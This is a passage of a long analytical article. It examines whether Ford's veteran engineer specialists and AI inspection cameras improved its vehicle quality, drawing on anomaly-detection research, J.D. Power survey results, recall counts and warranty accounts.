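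Some changes are easy to notice. If the connector changes from grey to black and the model starts to flag every vehicle, the operators will complain within minutes. The more dangerous changes make a bad part look good. For example, a new connector with a longer collar could look like the old one fully seated when it is only halfway in. The model would pass the half-seated connector every time, and the station's figures would seem to improve.

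To guard against this, plants can put a part with a known fault in front of the camera at the start of a shift and check that the system raises an alert. Car plants sometimes call such a part a red rabbit. The check takes a minute and would reveal a failed lamp or a phone knocked out of position. It won't reveal a new kind of fault, so after a design change someone has to work out how the new part could go wrong and prepare new examples.

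Engineers then retrain the model with pictures of the new part. They should also repeat the old tests, because a model can get worse at recognising old faults as it gets better at new ones. If the plant still builds vehicles with the old connector, it needs a model that handles both.

The experience of SERES, another Chinese carmaker, suggests how much of this work there is. SERES makes electric and hybrid cars, and it used to pay outside suppliers for a custom inspection model whenever a vehicle or component changed. According to IBM's *Scaling AI-powered quality inspections across manufacturing operations*, a customer story published in August 2026, SERES's own employees now label the pictures, train the models and adapt them as designs change. They have built more than 115 models for three factories, and the company says the cost of developing and deploying them has fallen by 60 percent.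 IBM wrote the story to sell its software, but the need for constant adaptation is plausible, and IBM would have little reason to exaggerate it.

None of this happens unless the person looking after the camera hears about the change. An engineer who approves a darker plastic may not know that a phone used for inspection in Kentucky depends on the colour. Ford has put engineering and manufacturing under one manager, which ought to make it more likely that such changes are passed on, but it hasn't described a procedure for doing so.

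### Are the specialists training their replacements?

Rosenholtz thinks the veterans' return may be only "a temporary victory" for human workers, because Ford won't need the veterans once they have trained the AI. In the statement it sent him afterwards, Ford didn't mention replacement or promise that the jobs will last. Ford executives have been more direct about the cameras, which they say are there to support workers, according to MENA TECH.

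Ford's chief executive, Farley, has made such assurances harder to believe. Rosenholtz points out that he has predicted AI will replace "literally half of all white-collar workers", a group that includes engineers. But Rogelberg reports his complaint that the country is short of 600,000 factory workers and that Ford's dealerships need 6,000 technicians immediately. By his account, then, the specialists' jobs are more at risk than factory or repair jobs.

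The United Auto Workers, which represents Ford's hourly plant workers in the United States, is more concerned with who benefits from automation. At the union's conference in June 2026, its president, Shawn Fain, argued that workers produce far more than they used to and haven't received their share. If AI continues to be "an accessory to that crime", he said, "it has to be stopped". He wants workers to get part of the money that carmakers save. His argument applies more directly to operators and line inspectors. The speech wasn't about the specialists, who are engineers and mostly aren't union members at Ford.

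Their tasks are also the ones that cameras can most easily take over. In Ford's paint shop in Chongqing, workers used to read paper tags to see which cars should get a black roof. Now software reads the instructions and sends each car to the right spray booth. Ford presents this as removing human error, but it hasn't said what happened to the workers. In Kentucky, however, it hired more than 200 inspectors while adding cameras, so automating some tasks doesn't have to mean fewer jobs.

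Rosenholtz's argument is partly right about the specialists. An expert's time is expensive, and a trained model can apply his judgement about one connector at dozens of stations on every shift. Ford doesn't have to ask him about that connector again until something changes. IBM also advertises that ordinary engineers and technicians can train the models, so a plant may need a veteran only to label the difficult cases.

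Something always changes, but keeping the models up to date wouldn't occupy many people. Suppose Ford had a separate model for each of 1,000 stations and retrained every one once a year. At 3.5 hours each, that comes to 3,500 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Collecting pictures and testing would multiply that figure several times, but the work would still need far fewer than 350 people. If training cameras were the specialists' main job, most of them would soon run out of work.

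The specialists' jobs almost certainly aren't temporary. Ford describes their main work as reviewing designs and teaching, and a model that recognises loose connectors can't teach or identify a badly designed connector. Some were also already at Ford when it promoted them, which doesn't look like temporary hiring.

The charge would be more serious if the tools help engineers design parts, as Poon's remark about design requirements suggests. Ford could record the objections that specialists raise in their weekly reviews, along with the failures they had in mind, and train a program to flag similar problems in new drawings. The veterans would then be teaching a machine the main part of their job. Ford hasn't said it is doing this, but its statements don't rule it out, and it would be a natural use for the experience that Poon regrets having neglected. Somebody would still have to judge whether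 the flagged problems were real and supply the lessons from new kinds of parts.

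## Is AI inspection only as good as its training information?

Charles Poon explains Ford's trouble with AI by claiming that the design requirements Ford fed to its tools were incomplete, that nobody had recorded what the most experienced engineers knew, and that better information would have made the tools work. SupplyChainBrain quotes his summary that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it".

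Even if Ford is right about the incomplete requirements and the unrecorded knowledge, its solution may not work, because an AI tool can also fail when the software doesn't suit the job, the camera is badly placed or nobody acts on the results. Poon was probably talking about design tools, which no outsider has tested. But his general remark also applies to inspection cameras, and researchers have tested how the quality of training information affects similar systems.

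### Why requirements leave out what engineers know

A connector can meet every written requirement and still be easy to leave half-seated, perhaps because the operator has to fit it one-handed behind a bracket. The requirements don't cover how the operator installs the connector, so a program that has only the requirements will approve the part.

Requirements also rarely include the reasons behind them. Suppose a rule limits how sharply a certain cable can bend. An engineer who remembers the broken cables that led to the rule can judge whether it applies to a new, more flexible cable, but someone who knows only the rule can't.

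Some expertise is hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Polanyi also gave the example of cyclists, who stay upright by steering into each wobble, more sharply at low speed than at high speed. Physicists can express this as a formula, but most cyclists have never seen it, and memorising it won't keep a beginner upright.

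Much of the knowledge Ford lost was probably not tacit in this sense. An engineer who remembers that a certain plastic cracked in cold weather could have written that down in five minutes. In an editor's note, The Autopian describes a similar problem at Chrysler, which didn't record nearly enough of its best practices before its veterans left. Chrysler also encouraged people to change departments every two years, so few stayed in one long enough to become experts.

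Two reader comments under that article illustrate the difference. One reader had left an industry after 26 years without recording anything, because his employer had never valued or paid for his expertise. The other writes down what he knows, as his employer requires, but finds that "there are things I know that I don't even realize I know" until somebody asks. The comments are anonymous and prove nothing about Ford. Still, an employer could have solved the first man's problem with time and money, but the second needs a colleague to ask the right question, as someone might in a design review.

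TechSpot describes much of the departed engineers' knowledge as undocumented, which could mean either forgotten facts or tacit skill. Ford can collect the facts in a database, but it can pass on the skill only by having experts demonstrate it.

### What happened when companies wrote the rules down

In the 1980s many companies tried to put their experts' knowledge into expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules and showed the specialist the results. The specialist would often see at once that a result was wrong and think of an exception, which became another rule. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who led much of the early work, called this process of acquiring knowledge the bottleneck of the field.

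Putting an expert's knowledge into software could work if the job was narrow enough. Aldo Cimino, an engineer at Campbell Soup for more than 40 years, knew how to repair the huge machines that sterilised its soup cans. Before he retired, Texas Instruments interviewed him at length and built a program of about 150 rules that helped plant workers diagnose common breakdowns. His case is similar to Ford's, except that Campbell acted before its expert had left.

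Broader jobs needed far more rules. The computer maker Digital Equipment used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. It began with several hundred rules and had around 10,000 by the end of the decade. A permanent staff had to keep rewriting the rules because the products kept changing.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineering professor, saw a more basic problem than the number of rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that experts mostly recognise situations from experience, without applying rules. An expert who has to state a rule falls back on the ones he learned as a beginner, so a program built on those rules performs like a beginner. If the Dreyfuses were right, Ford repeated an old mistake when it gave its AI design requirements, the part of its knowledge that was easiest to write down.

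Image recognition avoids some of this difficulty. An inspector who can't explain what a badly seated connector looks like can still sort 200 photographs into good and bad, and the model learns from his sorting. Polanyi's problem is therefore much less serious for a factory camera than for a program that checks drawings. Some of it remains, because the photographs don't show what the inspector knows by touch or from dealing with the supplier.

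### Wrong labels

Poon's remark was already familiar advice in manufacturing. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose company Landing AI had the car-parts maker Denso as a customer, had been promoting "data-centric AI". According to Fortune (2022), he argued that anyone can now get the best algorithms, so companies that succeed with AI stand out by how they gather and manage their data. Ng had a business interest in saying so, but later experiments can be used to check his claim.

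In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that learn only from pictures of good parts and flag anything that looks too different. The researchers, from the French car-parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel, imitated careless labelling by replacing some of the good training pictures with pictures of faulty parts. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a faulty part a higher fault score than a good one. Guessing would score 50 percent and a perfect detector 100 percent.

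| Faulty pictures among the "good" ones | PatchCore | SimpleNet | InReaCh |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 89.2 | 80.4 | 71.6 |
| 4% | 87.3 | 76.2 | 78.9 |
| 8% | 86.3 | 72.2 | 79.7 |
| 16% | 84.7 | 68.8 | 78.5 |

PatchCore lost 4.5 points at the highest level of contamination, and SimpleNet lost 11.6. InReaCh, which is designed to discard suspicious pictures during training, lost no points, but it scored lower than PatchCore at every level. So the harm from wrong labels depends heavily on the software.

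Even the lowest of these levels is probably higher than a car plant would see. Baitieva and colleagues justify the experiment partly on the grounds that human inspectors miss up to 25 percent of some kinds of defect. But if 1 percent of parts are faulty and inspectors miss a quarter of those, only about 0.25 percent of the "good" pictures will show a faulty part, which is one-sixteenth of the lowest level tested.

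*ISP-AD* (2025), which presents a large set of pictures from real production, estimates that 2 to 5 percent of the labels in one subset are wrong, for example because dirt got onto parts while they were being photographed. The software could still learn which variations were normal because it had tens of thousands of fault-free image patches.

*Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026) reports an even smaller effect from bad labels. Random errors in 5 percent of the labels lowered a detector's average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.006. A program had produced many of the labels, and three inspection experts largely agreed with it when they relabelled 6,000 of the pictures, covering 351 types of defect. Their agreement weakens the case for having a veteran label every picture.

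But random errors are the least harmful kind. Suppose a model has 1,000 training pictures of half-seated connectors, and 50 of them, or 5 percent, have the wrong label. If those 50 are a random mixture, the other 950 outweigh them. If they are instead all the pictures of connectors sitting a millimetre short of their normal position, the model will learn to pass every such connector. Inexperienced labellers are more likely to make consistent mistakes like these, which neither experiment tested. That is a good reason to have veterans label the borderline pictures, but it lacks direct evidence.

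### Too few pictures of faults

Missing examples seem to matter more than a few wrong labels, at least when the task is hard. *CDGP* (2026) compares detectors trained only on pictures of good parts with detectors also trained on pictures of parts labelled as faulty. On MVTec AD 2, a difficult set, the detectors trained only on good parts scored between 54.2 and 85.6 percent AUROC. Of the six also trained on faulty parts, five scored 97.5 or more, and three scored 100. On VisA, an older and easier set, the best scores were 97.7 without pictures of faulty parts and 99.3 with them.

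A score of 100 on a hard test is somewhat suspicious. The comparison used its own split of MVTec AD 2 instead of the official test. Because the dataset contains pictures of the same objects under several kinds of light, the same scratched part could have appeared in training under one lamp and in the test under another, which would have made the test too easy. Even so, the gap is large enough that fault pictures probably help a good deal.

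The retail goods pictured in the *Kaputt* dataset (2025) are harder to inspect than car parts because they come in many shapes, lie at any angle and sometimes have a printed design that looks like a hole. Detectors trained on many labelled examples of damage did well, but they did worse when trained on only a few. Detectors that look for anything abnormal, and the general vision-language models of the time, reached at most 56.96 percent, which is little better than guessing. Newer general models may do better, and inspecting car parts with Ford's fixed phones is also an easier task.

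More fault pictures don't always help, though, because the software can make poor use of them. Baitieva and colleagues also tested two detectors on VAD, a set of pictures of one real industrial part with more than 20 kinds of defect. The better of the two scored 89.0 percent after learning from 1,000 pictures of faulty parts, while PatchCore scored 88.0 percent without seeing any. The researchers suggest this is because such detectors learn partly from artificial faults they generate themselves, which may not look like the real ones.

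Artificial faults can still give a new detector a useful start, and a small number of real faults then improves its decisions, according to the journal version of *ISP-AD* (2026). Its preprint adds that manufacturers often know in advance what causes their defects. This is the best support inspection research gives to Poon's view of experience, because veterans are most likely to know those causes.

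### New lighting, and the MVTec AD 2 test

For years, researchers compared detectors on MVTec AD, a set of pictures that the German machine-vision company MVTec released in 2019. By the mid-2020s the best detectors scored above 99 percent, so researchers could no longer use the set to tell good detectors from mediocre ones. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presented a harder replacement with more than 8,000 pictures of eight kinds of product, including transparent vials, shiny cans and overlapping grains of rice.

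The detectors learn only from fault-free pictures. Some test pictures are lit differently from the training pictures. MVTec keeps part of the answers secret on its own server so that nobody can adjust a detector to fit them. When the dataset first appeared, the leading methods averaged below 60 percent on AU-PRO, a measure of how fully a detector outlines each defect while limiting false alarms.

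*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) reports that the method scored 99.7 percent AUROC on the old test set but only 63.4 percent on the new one, even though the researchers had retrained it on the right pictures of good parts from the new products. The new products were harder and the conditions more varied, and the old score had not predicted the drop.

The best scores on the secret test come from Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, an entry in a research competition held in May 2026. The competition used the F1 score, which combines the share of marked pixels that really belong to a defect (precision) with the share of the defect's pixels that the detector marked (recall):

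F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | F1, same lighting as in training | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, best of the 2025 competition | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

A detector with an F1 of 57 percent can still be useful, because a plant needs to judge each part correctly more than it needs a perfect outline of each defect. Suppose a scratch covers 120 pixels, and a detector marks 100 pixels, of which 60 are on the scratch. Precision is 60 percent, recall is 50 percent and F1 is about 55 percent, but an operator who looked at the marked spot would find the scratch at once.

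The scores behind the average also varied widely by product. SuperADD scored 88 percent on fabric and 12 percent on cans, and with mixed lighting its score on cans fell to 0.4 percent. Mixed lighting didn't affect its score on rice. Lighting matters much more for a camera inspecting shiny metal than for one inspecting cloth.

Baitieva and colleagues also added blur, shadows, colour changes and tilted views to the test pictures. PatchCore fell from 91.6 to 74.4 percent, and the seven other detectors scored between 48.6 and 65.2, close to guessing. Real changes in lighting, background and camera angle did less damage. On pictures of aircraft-engine blades with these changes, the best detector fell only from 84.8 to 81.8. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of the old MVTec pictures with random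 textures, and scores fell by 1.7 to 16 points.

These results support Poon's remark, since the detectors did worse in conditions their training pictures didn't cover. But the missing information often had nothing to do with expertise. Roming and colleagues made SuperADD less sensitive to lighting by randomly brightening or darkening the training pictures by up to 20 percent, which a program can do without help. In the background experiment, the remedy was to pick out the relevant area of the picture first. Ford's fixed phones do much of that by pointing at one spot.

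### Missing parts are harder than scratches

Detectors trained on images of good parts are weakest at finding missing or badly fitted parts, which is the main job of Ford's cameras. A scratch adds something unusual to the image, but Baitieva and colleagues explain that to catch a missing clip, the system has to detect the absence of something normal, which requires some representation of the whole assembly.

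In tests on MVTec LOCO, a dataset that includes many missing and misplaced parts, the best detector could clear only about 30 percent of the good products when allowed to miss 2 percent of the faulty ones. A person would have to check the other 70 percent. SuperADD has the same weakness. It often failed to flag broken-off pieces of wall plugs or an empty vial.

Changes in how the picture is taken probably make this worse. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) explains that these checks depend on the number, position and proportions of parts. If the picture gets darker, a part may no longer stand out from the background, and if the camera zooms out, every part looks smaller and appears in a different place. Earlier research had mostly tested how such changes affect the detection of surface damage, so much less is known about the kind of fault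 that matters most to Ford.

Ford trains its models on pictures of both good and bad assemblies, which should make a missing clip much easier to catch. A model trained on pictures of the empty socket doesn't have to infer from good assemblies alone that something is absent.

### The same pictures can give very different results

On MVTec AD 2, PatchCore scored 3.7 percent and SuperADD scored 57.4, although the same pictures of good vials, cans and rice were available to both. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Poon's remark, in which the training information decides how good the AI is.

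Part of the difference comes from another kind of training information. SuperADD uses DINOv3, a large image model with about 840 million internal settings, which had already learned from a huge general collection of pictures. That training information was excellent, but none of it came from someone who knows vials. SuperADD doesn't train the model further. It stores a compact description of the good parts and measures how much each new picture differs from that description.

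Large models of this kind can also work from very few pictures. *DriftAD* (2026) reports results for detectors that had only two example pictures of each product in the old MVTec set. Its own method scored between 87.7 percent, on transistors, and 99.6 percent, on carpet and leather. These scores overstate how well the detectors find defects, because they count every pixel and most pixels are easy ones that show nothing wrong. Still, detectors would once have needed far more than two pictures to attempt the job.

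Image resolution also affects how well inspection works. When Baitieva and colleagues enlarged the pictures from 128 to 512 pixels on each side, PatchCore could clear 60 percent of good parts instead of 33 percent, again while missing 2 percent of the faulty ones. Another detector, RD4AD, got worse when the pictures grew from 256 to 512 pixels. Sharper pictures are better information in a sense, but they depend on the company's choice of camera and software rather than on veterans' knowledge.

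A well-trained model can also miss defects because its alert threshold is too high. In one of Roming and colleagues' examples, SuperADD detected a scratch on sheet metal, but the threshold removed most of the scratch from the final result. Poor lighting can also cause a model to miss defects, and Ford China's motor line dealt with glare by using a red lamp, not by adding more expert labels.

So better information would probably improve a poor inspection camera, but it wouldn't reliably fix one. Nobody outside Ford can say whether the same is true of the design tools that Poon seems to have meant. The knowledge those tools lacked was probably harder to put into data than a label on a photograph, and Ford may have gained more by having the veterans sit in the design reviews. The Automotive News feature that The Autopian relays is consistent with this, as it reports that most of the valuable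 collaboration is between humans.

### "Only as good as the people using it"

Within a week, Ford gave a second version of the remark, that AI "is only as good as the people using it", in a statement that Rogelberg and Rosenholtz printed. Rogelberg's article contains both versions, and neither she nor Ford comments on the difference.

The change affects who is responsible. Whoever built the tool is at fault if the training information was poor, and the company can correct it once for every station. If the users are the problem, the company has to keep training or replacing people. The two remarks may also concern different tools. Poon was talking about design requirements, while the description of AI in the statement, "a powerful tool for catching potential quality issues", sounds more like the cameras. Yet the answer given in the statement is the 350 specialists, who aren't the operators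 who receive the cameras' alerts.

There is some evidence for the second version. In the mammogram experiment, experienced radiologists were less swayed by the AI's bad advice than inexperienced ones, so skilled users can sometimes correct a tool's mistakes. The Siemens factory test is weaker support than it seems, because the workers who caught more defects had a better display rather than more skill.

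Poon's version is better supported, at least for inspection. A good user can reject a false alarm, but when the camera passes a faulty connector, the operator gets no alert and has nothing to judge. Whether an alert appears depends partly on which faults and conditions the training pictures covered, and detectors that were nearly perfect on familiar pictures have failed badly on unfamiliar ones. But he should have dropped the word "only". The same pictures produced a useless detector with one piece of software and a fairly good one with another, and even a good detector needs a clear view of the part and a sensible threshold.

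## Did quality improve, and can the specialists be credited?

Ford's newest vehicles are probably better than the ones it sold in 2023. Their owners report fewer problems, and Ford has recorded lower repair costs in 2026. It still issues many recalls, though a lot of them concern vehicles it designed before the specialists arrived. Outsiders can't tell from the published figures how much of the improvement came from the specialists, because Ford changed so much else in the same three years.

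### What J.D. Power's survey counts

Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles in J.D. Power's 2026 Initial Quality Study, the fewest of any mainstream brand. Nissan came second with 156 and Buick third with 162. The average was 177 for mainstream brands and 175 for the whole industry. Two premium brands, Porsche and Genesis, did better than Ford.

The survey covers 78,514 people who had bought or leased a 2026 model, and J.D. Power adds dealers' data on repair visits. A "problem" can be something that works as designed but annoys the owner. Each problem counts equally, so a cupholder that doesn't fit the owner's bottle adds as much to the count as a failed transmission. Across the industry, the biggest improvement in 2026 was in cupholders, which had become easier to reach and better at holding different sizes of cup.

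J.D. Power bases its awards for individual plants on defects and leaves out design complaints. The top plant awards in 2026 went to Toyota, Hyundai and Porsche. The announcement names only winners, so Ford's plants may still have done well. Their defect-only scores would be a better test of the inspection cameras than the brand's overall rank.

Ford ranked tenth in 2025, according to Rogelberg. Ford says it had 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles in 2026 than in 2025, which puts its 2025 score at 193, one point worse than that year's industry average. The industry improved by 17 points. If Ford had only matched that improvement, it would have scored 176 and finished near the middle, so the industry-wide trend accounts for less than half of Ford's gain.

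Ford's 41-point improvement is too large to be due to chance, but its first-place finish might be. Suppose Ford and Nissan each had 5,000 responses and the number of problems per car has a standard deviation of 2 (both numbers are guesses). The standard error of each brand's average is then 2 / √5,000, or about 2.8 problems per 100 vehicles, and the standard error of the difference between two brands is √2 times that, or about 4. Ford's improvement is about ten times this standard error. Ford beat Nissan by 4 points, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time between two equally good brands.

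J.D. Power sells the data behind its rankings to carmakers, and winning brands can license the award, according to its *U.S. Initial Quality Study (IQS)*. This business interest is no reason to think it favoured Ford, because it could have sold the same licence to Nissan.

Other surveys also show Ford improving. Noble reports in *Ford had a record-breaking recall year* that Ford rose from 22nd to 11th in Consumer Reports' reliability ranking, its best place in 15 years. In J.D. Power's 2025 dependability study, which asks owners about their cars after three years, Ford was below average, although it and Lincoln were the most improved brands. Those cars were about as old as the specialist programme is now. The first owners of 2026 models won't have had their cars for three years until 2028, and a 90-day survey won't detect a bracket that cracks after 50,000 miles.

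### Why Ford still has so many recalls

Ford issued 153 recalls in the United States in 2025, covering almost 13 million vehicles, according to WhichCar. (Noble's count is 152.) The previous record for a single year was 77, set by General Motors in 2014.

Ford has issued fewer recalls so far in 2026 than it had by the same point in 2025, but the number of vehicles recalled hasn't fallen. Press reports put Ford at 51 recalls by late June, compared with about 90 by July of the previous year. The 34 recalls issued by 5 May already covered about 9.8 million vehicles, according to Motor1's *Ford Has Already Recalled 9.8 Million Cars This Year* (2026).

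Neither total is a good measure of quality. The recall count gives equal weight to a 2025 recall for engine failure that covered 156 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V344* (2026), and the largest recall of 2026, which covered 4,381,878, according to SlashGear's *Ford Has Had 19 Recalls In 2026 (And It's Only March)* (2026). The larger recall accounts for nearly half of the 9.8 million vehicles. It concerns a module that communicates with a trailer's lights and brakes, and the repair is a software update, according to the notice that Ford (2026) sent to dealers. Replacing 400,000 suspension parts could easily cost more than that update.

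A recall also appears in the figures for the year when Ford announces it, however old the vehicles are. These five recalls from 2026 show the range:

| Fault | Vehicles | Model years |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer module loses communication | 4,381,878 | 2022–2027 |
| Console trim peels and leaves sharp edges | 548,463 | 2018–2024 |
| Rear suspension link needs replacing | 411,591 | 2017–2019 |
| Engine block heater can short-circuit | 116,672 | 2013–2019 |
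| Front passenger seat moves by itself | 36,994 | 2025–2027 |

The suspension fault is in Explorers that left the factory between May 2017 and June 2019, according to Ford's *Vehicle Demonstration / Delivery Hold* (2026). A specialist hired in 2023 could not have kept those parts out of the cars. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, describes recalls as a lagging measure for this reason. On a Ford earnings call he said that older models "have to work their way out", and in June 2026 he told reporters he couldn't say when the numbers would improve.

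The age of the vehicles doesn't explain all of the recalls. The trailer fault stayed in production for years after Ford began adding specialists. The moving seat is in the Lincoln Navigator, built at the Kentucky plant where Ford added so many cameras and inspectors. Second-row passengers can adjust the front seat from a touchscreen, and residue on the screen can set the seat moving, according to Daily Voice's *Crash, Injury Risks Prompt Several Ford Recalls Amid Growing Safety Concerns* (2026). A camera on the line would never catch this fault. A good design review ought to include someone who asks what happens when the screen is dirty, though Ford may have settled this design before most of the specialists arrived. Ford filed the seat recall on 20 October, together with two others that include 2026 and 2027 pickups.

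About 40 of Ford's 2025 recalls were reissues of older software-related ones, according to Noble, because an audit found that Ford had no robust way to make sure the earlier updates had been installed. Without those 40, Ford would still have had more than 110 recalls that year, well above the old record. The problem continued in 2026. According to AutoInformed, several recalls in a mid-2026 batch covering about 172,000 vehicles resulted from earlier repairs that had gone wrong.

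Software and electronics account for much of the total. Motor1 (2025) found that electrical systems had the most recalls of any part of Ford's vehicles that year. An experienced hardware engineer can help with a badly placed connector, but not much with a bug that appears only when a driver fastens the seat belt before turning on the radio. Galhotra gave Noble a similar example to explain why Ford needs software that can try millions of such sequences.

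Pressure from the regulator also pushed up the recall count. In November 2024 Ford settled NHTSA's allegations that it had mishandled a recall of faulty reversing cameras, agreeing to a $165 million penalty and three years of closer supervision. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told LaReau that to anyone unaware of that pressure, Ford would seem to have "a quality disaster on its hands". Ford has also doubled the size of its safety team, and a larger team searching for old faults will find more of them.

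Ford can keep losing money and goodwill over a recall long after announcing it. Eight months after Ford began notifying the owners of those 156 vehicles, dealers had repaired 121. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs*, blames much of the delay on parts, since suppliers can need months to increase production of a replacement.

### What Ford spends on repairs

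When Ford sells a truck, it sets aside the amount it expects to spend on warranty repairs and recalls over the truck's life. It draws on that money as dealers make repairs. If a part turns out worse than expected, Ford sets aside more for trucks it has already sold. The annual figures come from *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Ford's annual report for 2025, and the half-year figures come from the quarterly report Ford (2026) published in July. The "total new cost" row adds the two rows above it.

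| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | First half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for repairs | 5,831 | 5,733 | 2,801 | 3,031 |
| Set aside for vehicles sold in the period | 6,294 | 6,707 | 3,351 | 2,939 |
| Added for vehicles sold earlier | 2,690 | 2,266 | 1,586 | 475 |
| Total new cost | 8,984 | 8,973 | 4,937 | 3,414 |

Ford announced in June that its warranty costs had fallen in 2025 and that it expected the trend to continue (FOX 13, 2026), but the 2025 total was almost exactly the same as the 2024 total. The claim probably leaves out the $571 million cost of recalling crossovers with faulty fuel injectors, which Ford (2025) treated as a "special item" and excluded from its adjusted profit. Without that cost, the 2025 total is about $580 million lower than the year before. The faulty injectors are still a quality problem, though investors may find it useful to separate unusual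 costs.

The fall in 2026 is much clearer. Total new cost dropped by about $1.5 billion in the first half, or by about $950 million excluding the injectors from the 2025 figure. This supports Ford chief executive Jim Farley's remark that lower warranty and recall costs were worth "literally hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". Cash payments rose, however, because Ford is still repairing the older vehicles.

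Most of the saving can't have come from design reviews, because about $1.1 billion of the $1.5 billion relates to vehicles Ford had already built and sold. The amount set aside for newly sold vehicles fell by $412 million, but Ford also shipped 8 percent fewer vehicles. The amount per vehicle fell from about $1,550 to $1,490, a reduction of roughly $130 million across the 1.97 million vehicles shipped in the first half of 2026.

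This figure is rough because Ford's shipments include some vehicles that its affiliates build, and because the mix of models changed. It may also be too low, since Ford bases its estimates on past claims and will lower them only gradually if new vehicles turn out better. But better designs should show up in this part of the saving, which is small so far.

Ford's third-quarter results don't settle whether quality improved. In *Ford Earnings*, an analyst's note from 29 October, Whiston (2026) credits the company with "a good job" on material and warranty costs but gives no warranty figure. Ford's adjusted operating profit rose 2.8 percent, compared with 21.6 percent at General Motors. Commodity prices, launch costs for the Super Duty and spending on a new electric platform affected Ford's profit, so it is a poor guide to quality.

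### The $4.8 billion and the $1 billion

Rogelberg writes that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, while other reports call the same sum warranty costs. The figure almost certainly covers both. Ford's accounts combine the two, as did AP (2024), which reported $2.3 billion of "warranty and recall costs" for one quarter of that year. Ford paid out $5.8 billion for both in 2024, so if recalls alone had cost $4.8 billion, only about $1 billion would have gone to ordinary warranty repairs worldwide.

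The $1 billion figure has a similar problem. Rogelberg's article first describes it as the warranty and material costs that Ford expects in 2026, then as the amount that Ford hopes to save. The second must be right, because Ford spent three times as much on repairs in the first half alone. Fortune (2025) reported the previous October that Ford was pursuing "another $1 billion in industrial cost reductions" for 2026. That target covers more than quality, and Ford could meet much of it by paying less for steel or seats, so it shouldn't be read as the value of the specialists' work.

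### What else changed at Ford

Ford attributes its first place to many causes, including the veteran engineers, the 2023 reorganisation, new senior leaders, closer work with suppliers, AI cameras and a complete overhaul of software testing. Daily engine teardowns and the extra line inspectors in Kentucky also belong on the list.

The specialists could have directly affected only part of the problem. Galhotra told Noble that when Ford began its quality campaign, its faults came fairly equally from design, manufacturing and suppliers. Design reviews mainly address design faults, although a good reviewer also asks whether a supplier can make the part and whether an operator can fit it.

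The survey results also point towards software. Ford's largest improvement was in infotainment (screens, phone connections and sound systems), where it did 11 points better than the industry average. That was nearly half of its total lead of 23 points. Ford credits software improvements for this. Its roughly 300 veteran engineers are in Vehicle Engineering, and the only one whose work the press has described in any detail is an expert on tailgates. Some of the others may work on electronics, but they are unlikely to be the main reason Ford's phone connections got better.

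The timing also makes it hard to credit the specialists. The Super Duty had a disastrous launch in 2023 but was the best vehicle in its segment in both 2025 and 2026. Ford had finished the truck's basic design before it hired most of the specialists. They may have helped correct individual parts since then, but better assembly and software updates could also explain much of the recovery.

### Did the experts rescue the AI?

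The popular story is that AI failed and the veterans rescued it. Galhotra's and Charles Poon's admissions in June partly support this, and Ford reached first place after hiring more experienced engineers. If the design tools really were approving bad parts, having an experienced engineer reject those parts at a weekly meeting would be a kind of rescue, even if nobody improved the software.

But Ford hasn't named a tool that failed, so no one can check whether any such tool works now. Ford also kept adding cameras, which would be odd if the technology were failing. At the Van Dyke transmission plant, the number of pumps with bad seals fell to zero within months of the camera's arrival, and no published account of that improvement mentions a specialist.

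Ford says AI "in tandem with deep technical expertise" produced the gains. This explanation fits the dates better, and it fits the work, because cameras and design reviews catch different kinds of fault. Ford also has a reason to prefer it, since it makes both investments look wise. Farley himself gave AI less credit. He told Bloomberg Television that Ford has AI vision tools, "but most of all, it's just old-fashioned hard work".

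"In tandem" is probably accurate if it means that experts and cameras each reduced some faults. But Ford has published no evidence that each made the other more effective, for example through veterans choosing better training pictures.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

Ford could find out a good deal from records it presumably already has. Specialists can't have started reviewing every vehicle programme on the same day, and cameras reached different plants in different years. Ford could therefore compare programmes that got one, both or neither during the same period. With invented numbers for warranty claims per 1,000 vehicles in the first three months, the result might look like this:

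| What the programme got | Claims before | Claims after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Cameras only | 110 | 85 | −25 |
| Specialists only | 95 | 65 | −30 |
| Both | 105 | 50 | −55 |

Claims fell by 10 even where Ford added neither cameras nor specialists, perhaps because of the reorganisation. Subtracting that 10 leaves an improvement of 15 for the cameras and 20 for the specialists. If these effects added up, programmes with both would have improved by 10 + 15 + 20 = 45. They improved by 55, and the extra 10 would be evidence that specialists and cameras make each other more effective. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

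Comparing programmes with and without the specialists shows their effect only if both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, and they might not have. Ford probably sent its best people to its worst vehicles first. A vehicle with a terrible launch tends to get better anyway as operators learn to build it, so the specialists would get credit for improvement they didn't cause. Ford could check whether warranty claims in the two groups were moving in parallel before the specialists arrived, and compare vehicles at the same number of months after launch.

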